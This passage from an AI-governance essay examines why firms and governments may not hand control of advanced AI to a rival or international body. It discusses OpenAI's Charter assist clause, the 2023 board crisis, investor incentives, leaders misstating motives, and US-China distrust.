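OpenAI once came much closer to promising a handover. In its Charter, published in April 2018, it warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

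A company that kept such a promise would give up its position and put its staff, and possibly its chips, to work for a competitor. The Charter did not require the competitor to give anything in return. It also named no outside judge to decide whether a project was safe enough or close enough to success, so OpenAI could decide for itself whether the promise applied.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. By September 2026 it was competing hard with Anthropic, which Karpf describes as "beating OpenAI at its own game". Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when it published the Charter, has built Anthropic with the stated purpose of developing AI carefully. But OpenAI could reasonably reply that it is as close to AGI as Anthropic, so nobody has triggered the clause. It could also argue that Anthropic's values or safety practices are not good enough.

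The nearest thing to a handover came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to seek a merger, but it could not have brought along the engineers who made the company valuable. A leader may therefore be unable to carry out a handover even if the board wants one.

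The promise also became more expensive to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a small nonprofit research group without shareholders, and it probably had little that a successful competitor would have needed. In 2025 it reorganised as a for-profit public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation and mostly owned by outside investors. Those investors would lose a great deal of money if the company stopped competing. Their interest in its profits is separate from any fear of how Anthropic would treat OpenAI.

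The unused clause shows how little an early, unenforceable promise to hand over control is worth. It does not prove that greed drives OpenAI, since its leaders may sincerely believe that the conditions have never been met. The recipient's promise to protect a former leader has the same weakness, because keeping either promise requires a large sacrifice that making it does not.

### Statements made for an audience

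Leaders have reasons to misdescribe their motives. A government that wanted to dominate AI would do better to talk about safety from China than to admit its aim. A company that wanted to weaken its competitors could ask for regulation in the name of humanity. Part of Karpf's criticism of Amodei is that good intentions and commercial interests can lead a person to the same proposals, and then even that person may not know which matters more.

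Fear is also easy to hide. An American official who worried about being at the mercy of other countries might prefer to say that the United States was winning, because admitting the worry would make the country look weak and could give other countries ideas about how to put pressure on it. The lack of public demands for protection against an international body is therefore weaker evidence that officials are unafraid than it first appears.

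American officials may have a simpler reason for not discussing such protections, which is that they don't intend to make a deal that would need them. If Trump does not believe that advanced AI is dangerous, he and his officials have no reason to study what a treaty body might do to the United States in 2040. A later administration that took the danger more seriously might start to worry about the body receiving control.

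### When rivals distrust each other or want different things

An actor may be reluctant to hand over control even if it is not greedy and does not fear the recipient. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If so, the United States could want a safe outcome, be content with an equal share, and still race because it did not trust China to stop.

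Each government has given the other reasons for distrust. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China has accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly, as ABC News reported. When Amodei suggested cooperating with China and restricting its access to chips in the same essay, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

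Critics of Amodei call this a security dilemma, in which one country takes steps it regards as defensive and another sees as a threat. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that he makes such a spiral more likely by emphasising hostility towards China. Amodei's position has some logic, since a country with a larger lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken. But the restrictions that protect the lead may convince China that any joint agreement is a trick.

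Distrust of a rival is different from fear of the recipient if the recipient is neutral. An inspectorate that both the United States and China trusted could reassure each about the other without either one handing over its AI. The two fears become hard to tell apart if China would help run the recipient, because the United States would then have to worry that China might cheat outside the body and vote against American interests inside it. Proposing an inspectorate without control over models would be a good way to tell which fear a government has, because a government that feared only the recipient's power should find this proposal much easier to accept.

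Governments also want different things from AI cooperation. Miliband wants global safety standards, while Kratsios wants allies to share in the benefits of American technology. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the General Assembly that human control over AI in war was urgent. China talks about helping poorer countries use AI. A leader may decline to hand over control because governments have not agreed on what the recipient should do with it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News, thought a formal agreement between Trump and Xi might be "near impossible", but that they could usefully start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

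Some of these aims would conflict even if everyone trusted each other. China wants countries to promote open-source models, and Bessent has said that the United States needs to develop more of them to compete with China. An international body cannot take control of a model that anybody can download. If the best models became open, a leader would have much less to hand over, and the body would have to control chips instead.
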